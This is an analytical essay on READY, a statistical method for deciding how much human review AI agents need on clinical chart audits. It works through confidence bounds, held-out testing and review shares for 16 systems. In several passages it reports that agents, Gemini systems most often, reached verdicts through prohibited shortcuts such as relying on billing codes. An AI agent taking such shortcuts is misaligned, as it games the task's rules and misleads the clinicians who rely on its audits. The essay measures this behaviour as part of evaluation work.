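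Measuring the clinicians' accuracy would take about 25 hours of their time, since GPT-5.4's policy sends 147 of the held-out cases to review, at ten minutes each. READY's formulas can then use the actual result of each review instead of the assumed accuracy of 0.9. If the clinicians got 90% right, the lower confidence bound on their accuracy would be about 85%, above the 80.5% that GPT-5.4 requires. GPT-5.6 Luna requires 89.0%. Even with roughly 2,400 reviewed cases, a test of a reviewer whose true accuracy is 90% would show that they exceed that threshold only about half the time.

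## Testing the chosen policy on new cases

A cutoff chosen because it did well on one set of cases will probably do a little worse on the next. The reliability measured for any cutoff includes some luck, and nobody knows its true reliability.

In an invented example, an organisation wants 80% reliability. At one possible cutoff, the agent's answers are accepted in 80% of cases and are right in 75% of those. A reviewer handles the rest and is right in 90% of them, so the true reliability is 78%, which is below the target. But on a sample of 375 cases, the measured figure is typically off by about 2 points, and about one time in six it reaches 80%. READY picks the cheapest cutoff that appears to meet the target, so it tends to pick cutoffs whose measured reliability is too high by chance. An agent that uses many different confidence percentages offers more cutoffs, and so more chances for one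 to look better than it is.

### Two halves

Chatrath and colleagues randomly split the 750 cases into a development half and a held-out half of 375 each. For each system, they chose a cutoff using only the development half, then applied it unchanged to the held-out half. They used the same split for all 16 systems, so every system was tested on the same cases.

The draw produced two fairly similar halves. The development half has 172 cases with the reference verdict Yes and 77 indeterminate ones, and the held-out half has 180 and 73. The 16 systems average about 70.7% accuracy in both halves, as calculated from the figures in the READY and CliniCARE-Bench papers.

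If a policy fails, the result is "not qualified" or "insufficient evidence". The organisation needs new cases to test an adjusted cutoff, because retesting on the same ones would turn the held-out half into a second development half.

The held-out cases had been used before, though. A month earlier, Chatrath and colleagues had published every system's accuracy and calibration on all 750 cases. They had also used 148 of those cases for experiments on the benchmark itself, and a random split would put about half of the 148 in the held-out half. So the team already knew roughly how well the agents did when it designed the procedure. This probably had little effect, because a mechanical rule sets each cutoff from the development half alone. Still, an organisation testing its own agent would do better to use cases that nobody has run before.

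### The five-point margin

A cutoff that only just meets the target on the development half will usually fail on the held-out half, even without bad luck. To qualify, a policy needs a lower confidence bound that reaches the target, and a good estimate is not enough. A policy whose true reliability exactly equals the target should pass a 95% test of this kind no more than about 5% of the time. Chatrath and colleagues therefore require each cutoff to beat the target by five points on the development half:

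$$\hat R_{\text{dev}} \ge Y + 0.05$$

Without the margin, 46% of the study's 496 policies qualified. With it, 95% did.

Chatrath and colleagues describe the margin as absorbing selection bias, meaning the tendency to choose lucky cutoffs. Most of it probably goes on the width of the confidence bound instead. At the 76% target, the lower bounds of the policies that leave some work to the agent are 2.3 to 3.7 points below the estimates. That leaves only about one to three of the five points for luck. The results at this target don't suggest much selection bias either, since 12 of those 15 policies reached 81% on the held-out half too. (Some agents offer so few cutoffs that the nearest one overshoots the requirement, which helps them here and also explains how some policies pass without a margin.)

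The 95% figure also makes the results look better than they are, because it includes policies that send every case to a person, all of which pass with a 90% reviewer. Adding a margin makes these policies more common, because fewer cutoffs meet the higher requirement.

READY doesn't explain why the margin is five points. It requires the evaluator to set the margin before looking at the held-out results, and a sensible size depends on the number of cases. With 1,500 held-out cases, the gap between the estimate and the bound would be about half as wide, so a smaller margin would be enough and people would have fewer cases to review.

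### Calculating the lower bound

At the 76% target, GLM-5.2 was right on about 249 (74.6%) of the 334 held-out cases its policy accepted. Its accuracy on future cases of this kind could be lower, and the Clopper-Pearson method gives a lower bound for it.

Suppose GLM-5.2's true accuracy on accepted cases were 65%. It would then almost never get 249 or more right out of 334, so 65% is not believable. Now raise the supposed accuracy until the chance of a result at least this good reaches 5%. That accuracy is the lower bound. For $k$ right answers out of $n$, it is the value of $p$ that solves

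$$\sum_{j=k}^{n}\binom{n}{j}p^{j}(1-p)^{n-j}=0.05$$

The method uses exact probabilities instead of a bell-curve approximation, so it also works for small samples. Ten right answers out of ten, for example, support only the claim that an agent's accuracy is at least 74%, because an agent with 74% accuracy would get all ten right 5% of the time.

The appendix to the READY paper sets out the rest of the calculation. For GLM-5.2, with the counts worked back from the published percentages, it goes as follows:

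1. Apply the frozen cutoff to the 375 held-out cases. GLM-5.2's policy accepts 334 and sends 41 to the reviewer.
2. Credit the reviewer with the assumed 90% of the 41, which is 36.9 successes. Adding the agent's 249 gives an estimated reliability of 285.9/375, or 0.762.
3. Calculate the Clopper-Pearson lower bound for 249 out of 334. It is about 0.703.
4. Combine that bound with the reviewer's assumed accuracy, in the same proportions as before:

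$$\frac{334}{375}\times 0.703+\frac{41}{375}\times 0.90\approx 0.725$$

5. Compare the result with the target. Since 0.725 is below 0.76, the policy does not qualify.

GLM-5.2 got 249 answers right but needed about 262 to pass. Its failure means that the evidence is too weak to rule out a reliability below 76%, though its true reliability could still be higher. If its true reliability were exactly 76.2%, it would take over 100,000 held-out cases to show that it exceeds 76%.

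### Why GLM-5.2 failed

On the development half, GLM-5.2 looked like one of the best agents in the study. It was right on 75.7% of cases, level with Opus 5 and GPT-5.5, so the procedure set a lenient cutoff for it, which sends only 10.9% of held-out cases to a person. On the held-out half, its results for each type of verdict imply an overall accuracy of about 71.5%. The average of the two halves matches the 73.6% that Chatrath and colleagues report for all 750 cases.

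Chance alone could explain GLM-5.2's fall, which is about 1.3 times the standard error of the difference between two halves of this size. Other systems moved by similar amounts. GPT-5.6 Luna fell from 69.9% to 63.7% and only just qualified, while Sonnet 5 rose from 72.5% to about 75%. GLM-5.2 would probably have passed if the two halves had swapped roles, because the procedure would have set its cutoff on the cases where it did worse and tested it on those where it did better. The study uses a single split, so it is unclear how often each system would qualify under different splits.

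The lenient cutoff made the fall more damaging, because nearly all of the policy's reliability depended on GLM-5.2's own accuracy. Chatrath and colleagues calculate that GLM-5.2 would have needed a margin of at least 7.5 points to qualify, which would have raised its review share to 32.0%, compared with 22.4% for Opus 5 and 21.3% for GPT-5.5. GLM-5.2 had the lowest review share in the study partly because of luck on the development half.

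### How much to trust the bound

In the main text, Chatrath and colleagues say that the bound should allow for chance variation in how many cases go to review. In another sample of 375 cases, GLM-5.2 could fall below the cutoff on more or fewer than 41. But the calculation in their appendix treats the 41 as fixed.

This makes very little difference. With $N$ held-out cases, and $c$, $a$ and $a_h$ as before, the variance of the reliability estimate is

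$$\frac{1}{N}\Big[\,c\,a(1-a)+c(1-c)(a_h-a)^2\,\Big]$$

The first term inside the brackets comes from uncertainty about the agent's accuracy on accepted cases, and the second from variation in the number of cases reviewed. The appendix includes only the first. For GLM-5.2, the two terms are 0.169 and 0.002, so including the second would lower the bound by about 0.03 percentage points. At the 76% target, the effect is largest for GPT-5.6 Luna, whose bound would fall from 76.4% to about 76.3%, and no system's result would change.

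Treating the reviewer's 90% accuracy as certain matters more. If clinicians had actually reviewed the 147 cases that GPT-5.4's policy sends them and got 90% right, chance variation in those reviews would lower the policy's bound by about half a point. The appendix's method also gives a policy of reviewing every case a bound of exactly 90%, with no allowance for chance, so it slightly favours policies that send more cases to people.

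Another problem is that the 95% confidence applies only to one agent, one policy and one target, all named in advance. An organisation that tests 16 agents and buys one that passes is more likely to be misled by chance. A standard correction divides the 5% allowance for error among the 16 tests. At the 76% target, this would disqualify GPT-5.6 Luna and, narrowly, MiniMax M3. Chatrath and colleagues acknowledge that claims about several policies at once need a special procedure, but they don't apply one.

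### New cases, familiar questions

A random split puts about 15 of each scenario's 30 cases in each half, so the held-out cases are new but come from the same 25 scenarios. The test therefore provides good evidence about how the policy would perform on more cases from those scenarios, but much weaker evidence about how it would perform on a new scenario.

The calculation is reasonable for a hospital that plans to run these same 25 audits in equal numbers. But if the claim is about clinical audit in general, the scenarios are a small sample. Under READY's own rule, the statistical unit has to match whatever the claim generalises to. If cases come in groups, such as several from one patient, customer or site, the calculation has to keep each group together. The clinical study does not keep cases from the same scenario together.

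The scores for each scenario in CliniCARE-Bench allow a rough correction. If cases come in groups of $m$ and the outcomes within a group have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of the average grows by a factor of

$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

GPT-5.4's accuracy ranges from 27% to 97% across the scenarios. This spread, minus the noise expected with 30 cases each, implies a $\rho$ of about 0.08. With 15 cases per scenario, the variance roughly doubles, and the gap between GPT-5.4's estimate and its lower bound grows from 3.1 points to about 4.5. The bound would fall from 79.7% to about 78.3%, which still meets the 76% target, but GPT-5.6 Luna would no longer qualify. This assumes that outcomes are as strongly grouped among accepted cases as among all cases, which can't be checked against the published results.

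Repeated patients could cause a similar problem. Chatrath and colleagues sampled 30 patients for each scenario but don't report whether the same patient can appear in more than one. If so, one patient's chart could be in both halves, though this probably didn't happen often. If every scenario drew at random from the same 20,000 patients, only about 13 pairs of cases among the 750 would share a patient. Patients with long and complicated records fit more scenarios, which would raise the number somewhat. The team could easily check for repeats using the patient identifiers.

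### How many cases a high target needs

The study's highest target is 85%. At 76%, an organisation accepts that almost one audit in four may be wrong. That might be tolerable for a first pass through old records, but many other kinds of work need much higher reliability, and the number of test cases needed rises quickly as the target increases.

Suppose that every case in a test succeeds. The test supports a reliability of $p$ with 95% confidence if a system with that reliability would produce such an unbroken run at most 5% of the time, so that $p^n \le 0.05$. The number of cases needed is

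$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln p}$$

For 99% reliability, this comes to 299 cases without a single failure. One failure raises it to 473.

| Reliability to support | Cases needed with no failures | Cases needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

The new cases must have measured outcomes, so a case sent for review counts only if someone has reviewed it. Repeated runs of the same case do not count as independent cases in READY.

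A realistic test needs more cases than the table suggests, since even a system that comfortably meets its target will sometimes fail. A system with a true reliability of 99.5% would need about 2,000 measured cases to have an 80% chance of qualifying at 99%. MLCommons (2025), a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, similarly argues that trust in agents' reliability may require testing across thousands of different tasks. The tasks need to differ because 2,000 cases of one audit question would provide little evidence about other questions.

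Testing for 99% reliability on the clinical audit would require much more accurate reference verdicts, not just more cases. If about 6% of the current verdicts are wrong, as the clinicians' check suggested, a flawless agent would score only about 94%. Reviewers would also have to be right at least 99% of the time, unless agents become far more accurate on the cases they keep.

### What a qualification covers

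A qualification applies to one agent system in one configuration, doing one kind of work. Chatrath and colleagues call the full description of what they tested an "evaluation lineage". It specifies the workflow and the population of cases, the model and its software, the tools, the evaluator and success criterion, the confidence signal and the evidence used. It also records exact identifiers for these, such as code versions and the random seed used for the split, so that others can reproduce the result.

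The record for each case contains the outcome, the agent's confidence, the other measurements and the cost. It also identifies the case and its statistical group, which an analyst would need for a correction like the one for scenarios above. If someone finds an error, they fix it in a new record, and earlier profiles keep their original meaning.

When an outside contributor adds a workflow, the independent reviewer checks the statistics as well as the work itself. The evaluator has to reproduce the success labels from the saved evidence, within a tolerance set in advance. The reviewer also checks that the split was fixed and that nobody used held-out cases to choose the policy. Checking for use of held-out cases is hard because a record can show which cases the selection program used but not which results its author had already seen. Chatrath and colleagues don't report this kind of independent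 review for their own clinical workflow.

### When a qualification lapses

Changing the reliability target or an assumption about reviewers only requires redoing the arithmetic. Changing the success criterion may require regrading the saved runs, and testing a new model requires new runs.

Changing the target after seeing the results can turn a failure into a pass. GLM-5.2 fails at targets of 71% and 76% but qualifies at 80%, because the higher target requires a stricter cutoff, which raises its review share to 37.6% and its lower bound to 81.6%. A hospital that wanted 76% could therefore see the agent fail, raise its target to 80%, recompute the results from the existing records and announce that the agent had qualified.

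In this case, the policy is probably sound, since its bound stays above 80% even after a correction for trying three targets. But trying targets until one passes uses the held-out half to search for a good policy, which freezing the cutoff is supposed to prevent. READY allows an organisation to recompute a profile when its assumptions change, but requires new held-out cases for any policy change made after seeing the results. An organisation that changes its target because of a failed test should therefore test the new policy on new cases.

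A stricter success criterion can also let a failing agent qualify. When Chatrath and colleagues counted prohibited shortcuts as failures, GLM-5.2 qualified at the 76% target with 44.8% review. Across all targets and systems, the number of qualifying policies rose from 469 to 488 out of 496. The stricter criterion lowered success rates on the development half, so the procedure chose more cautious cutoffs, which held up better on new cases. Whether an agent qualifies is therefore not very informative without its review share.

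A new model version needs a new test even if it is generally better. GPT-5.6 Sol requires a 32.5% review rate at the 76% target, compared with 21.3% for its predecessor, GPT-5.5. A new clinical guideline can also require new runs, because it may change both the correct verdicts and the policy library that agents consult.

The mix of cases can change without anyone altering the system. In the benchmark, 4% of cases concern a pneumonia severity score, and GPT-5.4 was right on 27% of them. If these made up 20% of a hospital's audits, with the rest in their original proportions, GPT-5.4's overall accuracy would fall from 71% to about 64%. If its accuracy on accepted cases fell by the same amount and the same share of cases went to review, its reliability at the frozen cutoff would drop from 82.8% to about 78%. The lower bound on a sample of the same size would then be about 75%, which is below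 the target. The drop would be smaller if GPT-5.4's confidence were low on the pneumonia cases, so that more of them went to review.

A hospital relying on the published results would face this kind of shift from the first day, because the records come from another hospital, cover a hand-picked mix of cases, and date from 2008 to 2019. To qualify an agent for its own audits, the hospital would need to repeat the procedure on its own recent cases.

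The hospital would learn about new tools or a disclosed change of model from version records, but it would need its own monitoring to spot an increase in pneumonia audits. READY does not cover that monitoring.

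## What READY found about 16 agent systems

At the 76% target, 14 of the 16 agent systems qualified under a policy that accepts some of their verdicts without review. Gemini 3.1 Pro qualified only with a person reviewing every case, because it states few different confidence percentages, and GLM-5.2 failed because it did worse on the new cases. The table gives the profiles that Chatrath and colleagues report, ordered by review share and assuming, as usual, that the reviewer is 90% accurate. They publish overall accuracy for the development half only, so the held-out figures here come from adding up each system's correct verdicts of each type.

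| System | Accuracy, development half (%) | Accuracy, held-out half (%) | Review share (%) | Estimated reliability (%) | Lower bound (%) | Qualifies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7 | 71.5 | 10.9 | 76.2 | 72.5 | No |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.7 | 76.5 | 21.3 | 84.3 | 81.1 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.7 | 75.5 | 22.4 | 83.9 | 80.7 | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5 | 75.2 | 29.6 | 85.6 | 82.6 | Yes |
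| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.1 | 73.3 | 32.5 | 84.2 | 81.2 | Yes |
| MiniMax M3 | 66.4 | 65.3 | 33.9 | 80.9 | 77.7 | Yes |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 68.8 | 72.5 | 37.1 | 83.2 | 80.2 | Yes |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 71.7 | 74.1 | 38.4 | 85.0 | 82.1 | Yes |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 70.4 | 73.3 | 38.7 | 84.7 | 81.8 | Yes |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8 | 69.3 | 39.2 | 82.8 | 79.7 | Yes |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 69.9 | 63.7 | 41.6 | 79.6 | 76.4 | Yes |
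| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 68.5 | 68.8 | 44.0 | 83.9 | 81.0 | Yes |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 67.5 | 65.3 | 49.1 | 85.0 | 82.2 | Yes |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 66.4 | 64.3 | 61.9 | 87.4 | 85.1 | Yes |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 65.9 | 67.2 | 67.7 | 86.0 | 83.7 | Yes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9 | 74.4 | 100.0 | 90.0 | 90.0 | Only with full review |

Estimated reliability is a poor way to rank these agents. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen 3.7 Plus and Kimi K2.7 Code have the three highest estimates because people would review most of their cases. Review share is a better way to compare the systems that qualify, and GPT-5.5 and Opus 5 have the lowest.

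Even those two would let through many mistakes. Opus 5's policy accepts 291 of the 375 held-out verdicts, 52 of them wrong, and GPT-5.5's policy accepts 295, 51 of them wrong. With either policy, about one audit in seven would end in an error that no reviewer saw, a rate that a 76% target allows.

The ranking is also an average over 25 different audits. In the benchmark's paper, Chatrath and colleagues compared every pair of systems on every scenario, and the system with the lower overall accuracy did better in 30% of comparisons. Fourteen of the 16 systems came first or tied for first on at least one scenario. With only 30 cases per scenario, some of this is noise, but a hospital that needs only one kind of audit shouldn't assume that GPT-5.5 is the right choice.

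These models date from around mid-2026, and several already have successors. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5*, 2026) and Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 28 September. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September (Franzen, *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, 2026), and GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November (Rojas, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, 2026). The READY paper profiles none of these successors.

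Some improvements are large. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5* (2026) reports that Sonnet 5.5 scored 70.6% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, compared with 10.3% for Sonnet 5. These scores are weak evidence of how much review Sonnet 5.5 would need on clinical audits.

### Targets of 71% and 80%

Chatrath and colleagues also publish full results for targets of 71% and 80%. The table shows the review shares for ten of the systems and the average for all 16.

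| System | Review share at 71% | At 76% | At 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.8 | 22.4 | 37.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.9 | 21.3 | 38.1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 1.1 (fails) | 10.9 (fails) | 37.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12.0 | 29.6 | 41.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.5 (fails) | 39.2 | 59.2 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 22.7 | 61.9 | 61.9 |
| MiniMax M3 | 33.9 | 33.9 | 61.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 37.1 | 37.1 | 84.5 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 38.4 | 38.4 | 100.0 |
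| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 33.6 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Average of all 16 | 24.1 | 41.8 | 64.1 |

Raising the target by nine points adds 40 reviews per 100 cases on average, and the added reviews yield fewer correct results as the target rises. For Opus 5, going from 71% to 76% adds 81 reviews on the 375 held-out cases and about 30 correct results. Going from 76% to 80% adds another 58 reviews but only about 12 correct results, because most of those reviews are of cases that Opus 5 had already got right.

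When the required accuracy is 71%, Opus 5 works almost unattended, with three cases going to review. The study adds a five-point margin, which raises the requirement on the development cases to 76%. Opus 5 was right on 75.7% of them, so it needed only those few reviews to make up the difference.

The number of systems that qualify rises with the target, from 14 at 71% to 15 at 76% and all 16 at 80%. As with GLM-5.2, a stricter target leads to more cautious cutoffs, and at 80% all three Gemini systems qualify with a person reviewing everything.

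### GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5

In the paper's main example, GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 have nearly the same accuracy, but at the 76% target GPT-5.4 needs 39.2% review and Sonnet 5 needs 29.6%. Chatrath and colleagues attribute the gap to how well each agent's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, rather than to accuracy.

The accuracies come from the development half, where GPT-5.4 was right on 273 cases and Sonnet 5 on 272. On the held-out half, they were not close. The paper gives the share of each type of verdict and how often it was right, which is enough to recover the counts:

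| Verdict given | GPT-5.4: times given | GPT-5.4: right | Sonnet 5: times given | Sonnet 5: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 134 | 119 | 164 | 140 |
| No | 158 | 104 | 137 | 100 |
| Lack of Data | 67 | 32 | 60 | 38 |
| Medically Ambiguous | 16 | 5 | 14 | 4 |
| Total | 375 | 260 | 375 | 282 |

That makes 69.3% for GPT-5.4 and 75.2% for Sonnet 5. Combining the two halves gives 71.1% for GPT-5.4 and 73.9% for Sonnet 5, matching the figures in the benchmark's paper for all 750 cases. The CliniCARE-Bench leaderboard would have shown Sonnet 5 ahead by 2.8 points.

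This weakens the main claim less than one might expect. A policy's review share depends on the cutoff and the agent's stated confidence, not on whether the agent's answers on the held-out cases are right. The procedure set both cutoffs on the development half, where the two agents were equally accurate, so Sonnet 5's higher accuracy on the held-out half cannot have lowered its review share.

Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 had the same target, but Sonnet 5 reached 85.6% and GPT-5.4 reached 82.8%, so the paper is wrong to describe GPT-5.4 as needing a third more human work "for the same reliability". Sonnet 5 finished ahead because it was more accurate before review. Each review improved the two systems' results by about the same amount, since Sonnet 5's own verdict was right on 55% of the cases it sent to review and GPT-5.4's on 56%. Sonnet 5's higher held-out accuracy is also part of the reason it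 can tolerate a much less accurate reviewer than GPT-5.4 can.

The two agents may also differ in general accuracy. The 2.8-point difference on all 750 cases is small enough to be chance. Among the agents other than Gemini 3.1 Pro, though, each extra point of accuracy on the development half goes with about 3.5 points less review at the 76% target. If the 2.8-point difference is real, it would correspond to about 10 points less review, as much as the whole gap in the paper's example.

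If the procedure had set its cutoffs on the held-out half instead, Sonnet 5 would have reached the required 81% with a 12.0% review rate, while GPT-5.4 would have needed between 29.3% and 39.2%. That gap of at least 17 points could not all have been attributed to confidence, because Sonnet 5 was also almost six points more accurate on those cases.

### How stable is the gap?

Sonnet 5 needs less review than GPT-5.4 in every comparison that Chatrath and colleagues publish, but the size of the difference varies greatly. Unless the table lists different settings, the target is 76%, the reviewer is 90% accurate, and success means a correct verdict.

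| What changes | GPT-5.4 review share (%) | Sonnet 5 review share (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 39.2 | 29.6 | 9.6 |
| Target of 71% | 12.5 (fails) | 12.0 | 0.5 |
| Target of 80% | 59.2 | 41.6 | 17.6 |
| 80% accurate reviewer | 68.8 | 41.6 | 27.2 |
| Perfect reviewer | 27.2 | 25.6 | 1.6 |
| A person reviews every indeterminate verdict | 31.2 | 21.1 | 10.1 |
| Stricter success criterion | 46.9 | 41.6 | 5.3 |

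A demanding target widens the gap much as a mediocre reviewer does, and with an easy target it almost disappears.

The 9.6-point gap also depends on a few cases. When the reviewer is 95% accurate, the procedure gives GPT-5.4 a cutoff that sends 29.3% of cases to review. With a 90% accurate reviewer, the same cutoff is five points less reliable on the reviewed cases, or about 1.5 points less reliable overall. It can therefore have missed the required 81% by at most 1.5 points, which is about six of the 375 development cases. If six more of GPT-5.4's confident answers on those cases had been correct, its review share would have stayed at 29.3%, slightly below Sonnet 5's 29.6%.

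Similarly, about five more right answers would have lowered Sonnet 5's share to 25.6%. So the study supports the conclusion that Sonnet 5 needs less review than GPT-5.4 on this work, but the 10-point difference isn't precise enough for an organisation to plan its staffing around.

The gap is in the number of reviews and doesn't account for how long each one takes. Sonnet 5's reports may take longer to check. In the benchmark's paper, a language model judged whether the evidence cited for each clinical claim supported it, and found that it did for 96% of GPT-5.4's claims and 87% of Sonnet 5's. A reviewer who follows up every citation would find about three times as many problems in a Sonnet 5 report. The difference seems to depend more on the agent software than on the model, as all five systems in OpenAI's Codex scored between 96% and 97% and both in Anthropic's Claude Code scored below 89%.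 It is not known whether the extra problems slow reviewers down.

### Overshoot

Two other agents, Qwen 3.7 Plus and MiniMax M3, were each right on 249 of the 375 development cases. To reach the 76% target, Qwen needs a review rate of 61.9% and MiniMax needs 33.9%. This is the opposite of what the paper's argument implies, because Qwen's confidence is better at identifying its mistakes, with an AUROC of 0.711 against 0.676.

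The cause is overshoot, where a policy is more reliable than the target requires because no cutoff that sends fewer cases to a person meets the target. In the published results, Qwen's policies send 22.7%, 31.5% or 61.9% of cases to a person. The gap between the last two probably exists because about 30% of its cases share one confidence percentage and so go to review together.

By the same reasoning as for GPT-5.4, Qwen's 31.5% cutoff reached between about 78% and 79% reliability on the development half, short of the 81% it needed. The next cutoff almost doubled the amount of review and raised reliability to 87.4% on the held-out half, 11 points above the target. MiniMax happened to have a more useful cutoff. Qwen used 18 different percentages on the held-out cases and MiniMax used 19, so the number of percentages doesn't explain the difference.

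At other targets, the comparison changes. Qwen needs 11 points less review than MiniMax at a 71% target, 28 points more at 76% and about the same at 80%. A difference at any single target may reflect where the two agents' cutoffs happen to fall. Chatrath and colleagues therefore call the review share at one target a "noisy summary" and recommend comparing agents on the whole curve of review share against reliability target.

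Averaged over the three targets in the paper's tables, Qwen needs 49% review and MiniMax 43%, so the gap falls from 28 points to 6. GPT-5.4 averages 37.0% and Sonnet 5 averages 27.7%, a gap of 9.3 points, which is close to their gap at the 76% target alone. The paper's main example is therefore fairly typical for that pair, but some other pairs would have made a misleading example.

Eleven pairs of systems nearly tied on the development half, finishing within two cases of each other, but had different AUROCs. At the 76% target, the system with the higher AUROC needs less review in only six of the 11 pairs, about what chance would produce. At 71%, it needs less in seven. At 80%, one pair ties because a person reviews everything for both systems, and the system with the higher AUROC needs less review in eight of the other ten pairs. In the remaining two, it needs more review by less than a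 point.

The pairs overlap, so these are not independent tests, but they suggest that a better confidence signal reduces review when the target is high enough to require a lot of it. At 76%, the position of the cutoffs often matters more than the quality of the signal.

Overshoot still matters to a buyer, though. A hospital that adopts Qwen with a 76% target and a fixed cutoff would have to review 62% of its cases. The whole curve would show the hospital that Qwen is better than that figure suggests, but wouldn't reduce the work. The hospital could reduce it by reviewing only a random sample of the tied cases. If Qwen's stricter cutoff was about as reliable on the development half as on the held-out half, reviewing a fifth to a third of the tied cases would have reached 81%, with roughly 40% of all cases reviewed.

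Xue and colleagues cite Qwen in the announcement as the clearest example of how accuracy and knowing when to escalate are different skills. They correctly say it has the best signal of any system tested, but they don't mention that it needs more review at the 76% target than all but two of the other systems.

### Results under the stricter criterion

Chatrath and colleagues repeated the analysis with the stricter criterion, which counts a case as a success only if the verdict is right and the agent took no prohibited shortcut. Averaged over all 31 targets and 16 systems, the review share rises from 53.0% to 69.8%. At the 76% target, it rises from 41.8% to 64.8%, and every system qualifies.

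| System | Success rate, simple (%) | Success rate, stricter (%) | Review share, simple (%) | Review share, stricter (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 75.7 | 70.9 | 21.3 | 35.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.7 | 69.6 | 22.4 | 37.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5 | 65.1 | 29.6 | 41.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8 | 68.3 | 39.2 | 46.9 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 66.4 | 54.1 | 61.9 | 61.9 |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 65.9 | 53.1 | 67.7 | 67.7 |
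| MiniMax M3 | 66.4 | 55.2 | 33.9 | 79.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 68.8 | 56.3 | 37.1 | 84.5 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 71.7 | 58.7 | 38.4 | 100.0 |

The success rates are for agents working alone on the development half. The agents' confidence distinguishes failures from successes about as well under either criterion, and no AUROC changes by more than 0.032. The extra review is due to the lower success rates.

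The Gemini systems are affected most. Across the benchmark, between a sixth and a fifth of their correct verdicts involved a prohibited shortcut, compared with about one in sixteen for GPT-5.5. Required review rises from about 38% to 100% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.6 Flash. Gemini 3.1 Pro already needed full review.

Qwen and Kimi need no extra review under the stricter criterion, because their reliability under the simple one was far enough above the requirement. Qwen's reliability falls from 87.4% to 81.5% at the same cutoff, which still qualifies. MiniMax had a much smaller margin, and its review share more than doubles. As a result, Qwen goes from needing 28 percentage points more review than MiniMax to needing 18 points less.

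These figures may understate the review required. The study keeps the reviewer at 90% under the stricter criterion, even though the reviewer now has to correct bad investigations as well as wrong verdicts. For example, if an agent correctly answered Yes but relied on a billing code, the reviewer still has to find the laboratory results that establish the answer.

The appendix to the READY paper contains an error about these results. Chatrath and colleagues write that the stricter criterion strengthens their main example because GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 become "two undeployable systems". But their table shows that both qualify, GPT-5.4 with 46.9% review and Sonnet 5 with 41.6%. Only the three Gemini models need full review. The sentence follows a passage about the two Gemini Flash systems, so it may be left over from a draft that used a different pair.

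The correct figures support the paper's argument better than the mistaken sentence does. Under the stricter criterion, GPT-5.4 led by 3.2 points on the development half, yet Sonnet 5 still needed less review. A lead in accuracy would normally reduce an agent's review share, so the confidence signal must have outweighed it, though the positions of the cutoffs could again have helped. In the benchmark's paper, both agents reach a correct verdict without a prohibited shortcut in 65.6% of all 750 cases. This is a closer tie than the 72.8% and 72.5% in the READY paper's main example, but their review shares still differ by 5.3 points.

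### "Opposite deployment verdicts"

GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 both qualify at the 76% target, so READY gives them the same deployment verdict. In the announcement, Xue and colleagues go further than the paper and use these two agents to illustrate their claim that "identical benchmark scores can have opposite deployment verdicts". An organisation might still prefer Sonnet 5 because it needs fewer reviews.

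GLM-5.2 would have been a better example. It got 284 of the 375 development cases right, as many as Opus 5 and GPT-5.5, but it fails at the 76% target while the other two qualify. GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 also get opposite verdicts, but at the 71% target, where GPT-5.4 fails with 12.5% review and Sonnet 5 qualifies with 12.0%.

In both examples, however, the agent that failed also became less accurate on the held-out half, while the others stayed as accurate or improved. GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5 both have an AUROC of 0.652, so a difference in confidence signals can't explain why GLM-5.2 failed where GPT-5.5 passed.

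The opposite verdicts also disappear at the 80% target. GLM-5.2, Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 all qualify, and their review shares differ by at most two cases out of 375.

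## How READY compares with other tests of agent reliability

READY tests whether an agent and a human reviewer together are reliable enough for one kind of work, and how much reviewing that takes. Most other tests leave out the reviewer and measure how good an agent's work is, or how consistently it performs when someone repeats or disturbs its task. An agent can do well on one of these tests and badly on another.

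### Tests of professional work

OpenAI's GDPval compares a model's finished work with an expert's on the same assignment. Agents' Last Exam tests whether an agent that operates a computer can complete long pieces of real professional work. Chatrath and colleagues consider these benchmarks compatible with READY, which could use their results as evidence.

READY would need more than the published scores, though. Suppose graders prefer an agent's reports to an expert's half the time. The agent might be fit for use if its other reports are merely less polished, and unfit if they contain serious errors, so someone would have to decide which reports are acceptable. READY would also need a confidence percentage or similar signal for each report, and enough assignments of the kind the organisation actually handles.

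Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that GDPval and Agents' Last Exam are wrong to choose fields of work by their share of GDP or a standard list of occupations. Their own benchmark, GDPx, has 206 tasks in fields where they expect advanced AI to matter most, such as chip design and law. The choice of fields matters for tracking AI progress, but a hospital that wants an agent for its own audits needs cases from those audits, which neither approach supplies.

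On current tests of this kind, even the best agents fail often. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* include multi-hour tasks in investment banking, corporate law and consulting, on which Claude Sonnet 5.5 scores 75.5% and Claude Opus 5.5 scores 73.5%. Each score has a margin of error of almost five points, so the order could easily be due to chance. The scores also don't show which model's work needs less checking, which a buyer choosing between the two would want to know.

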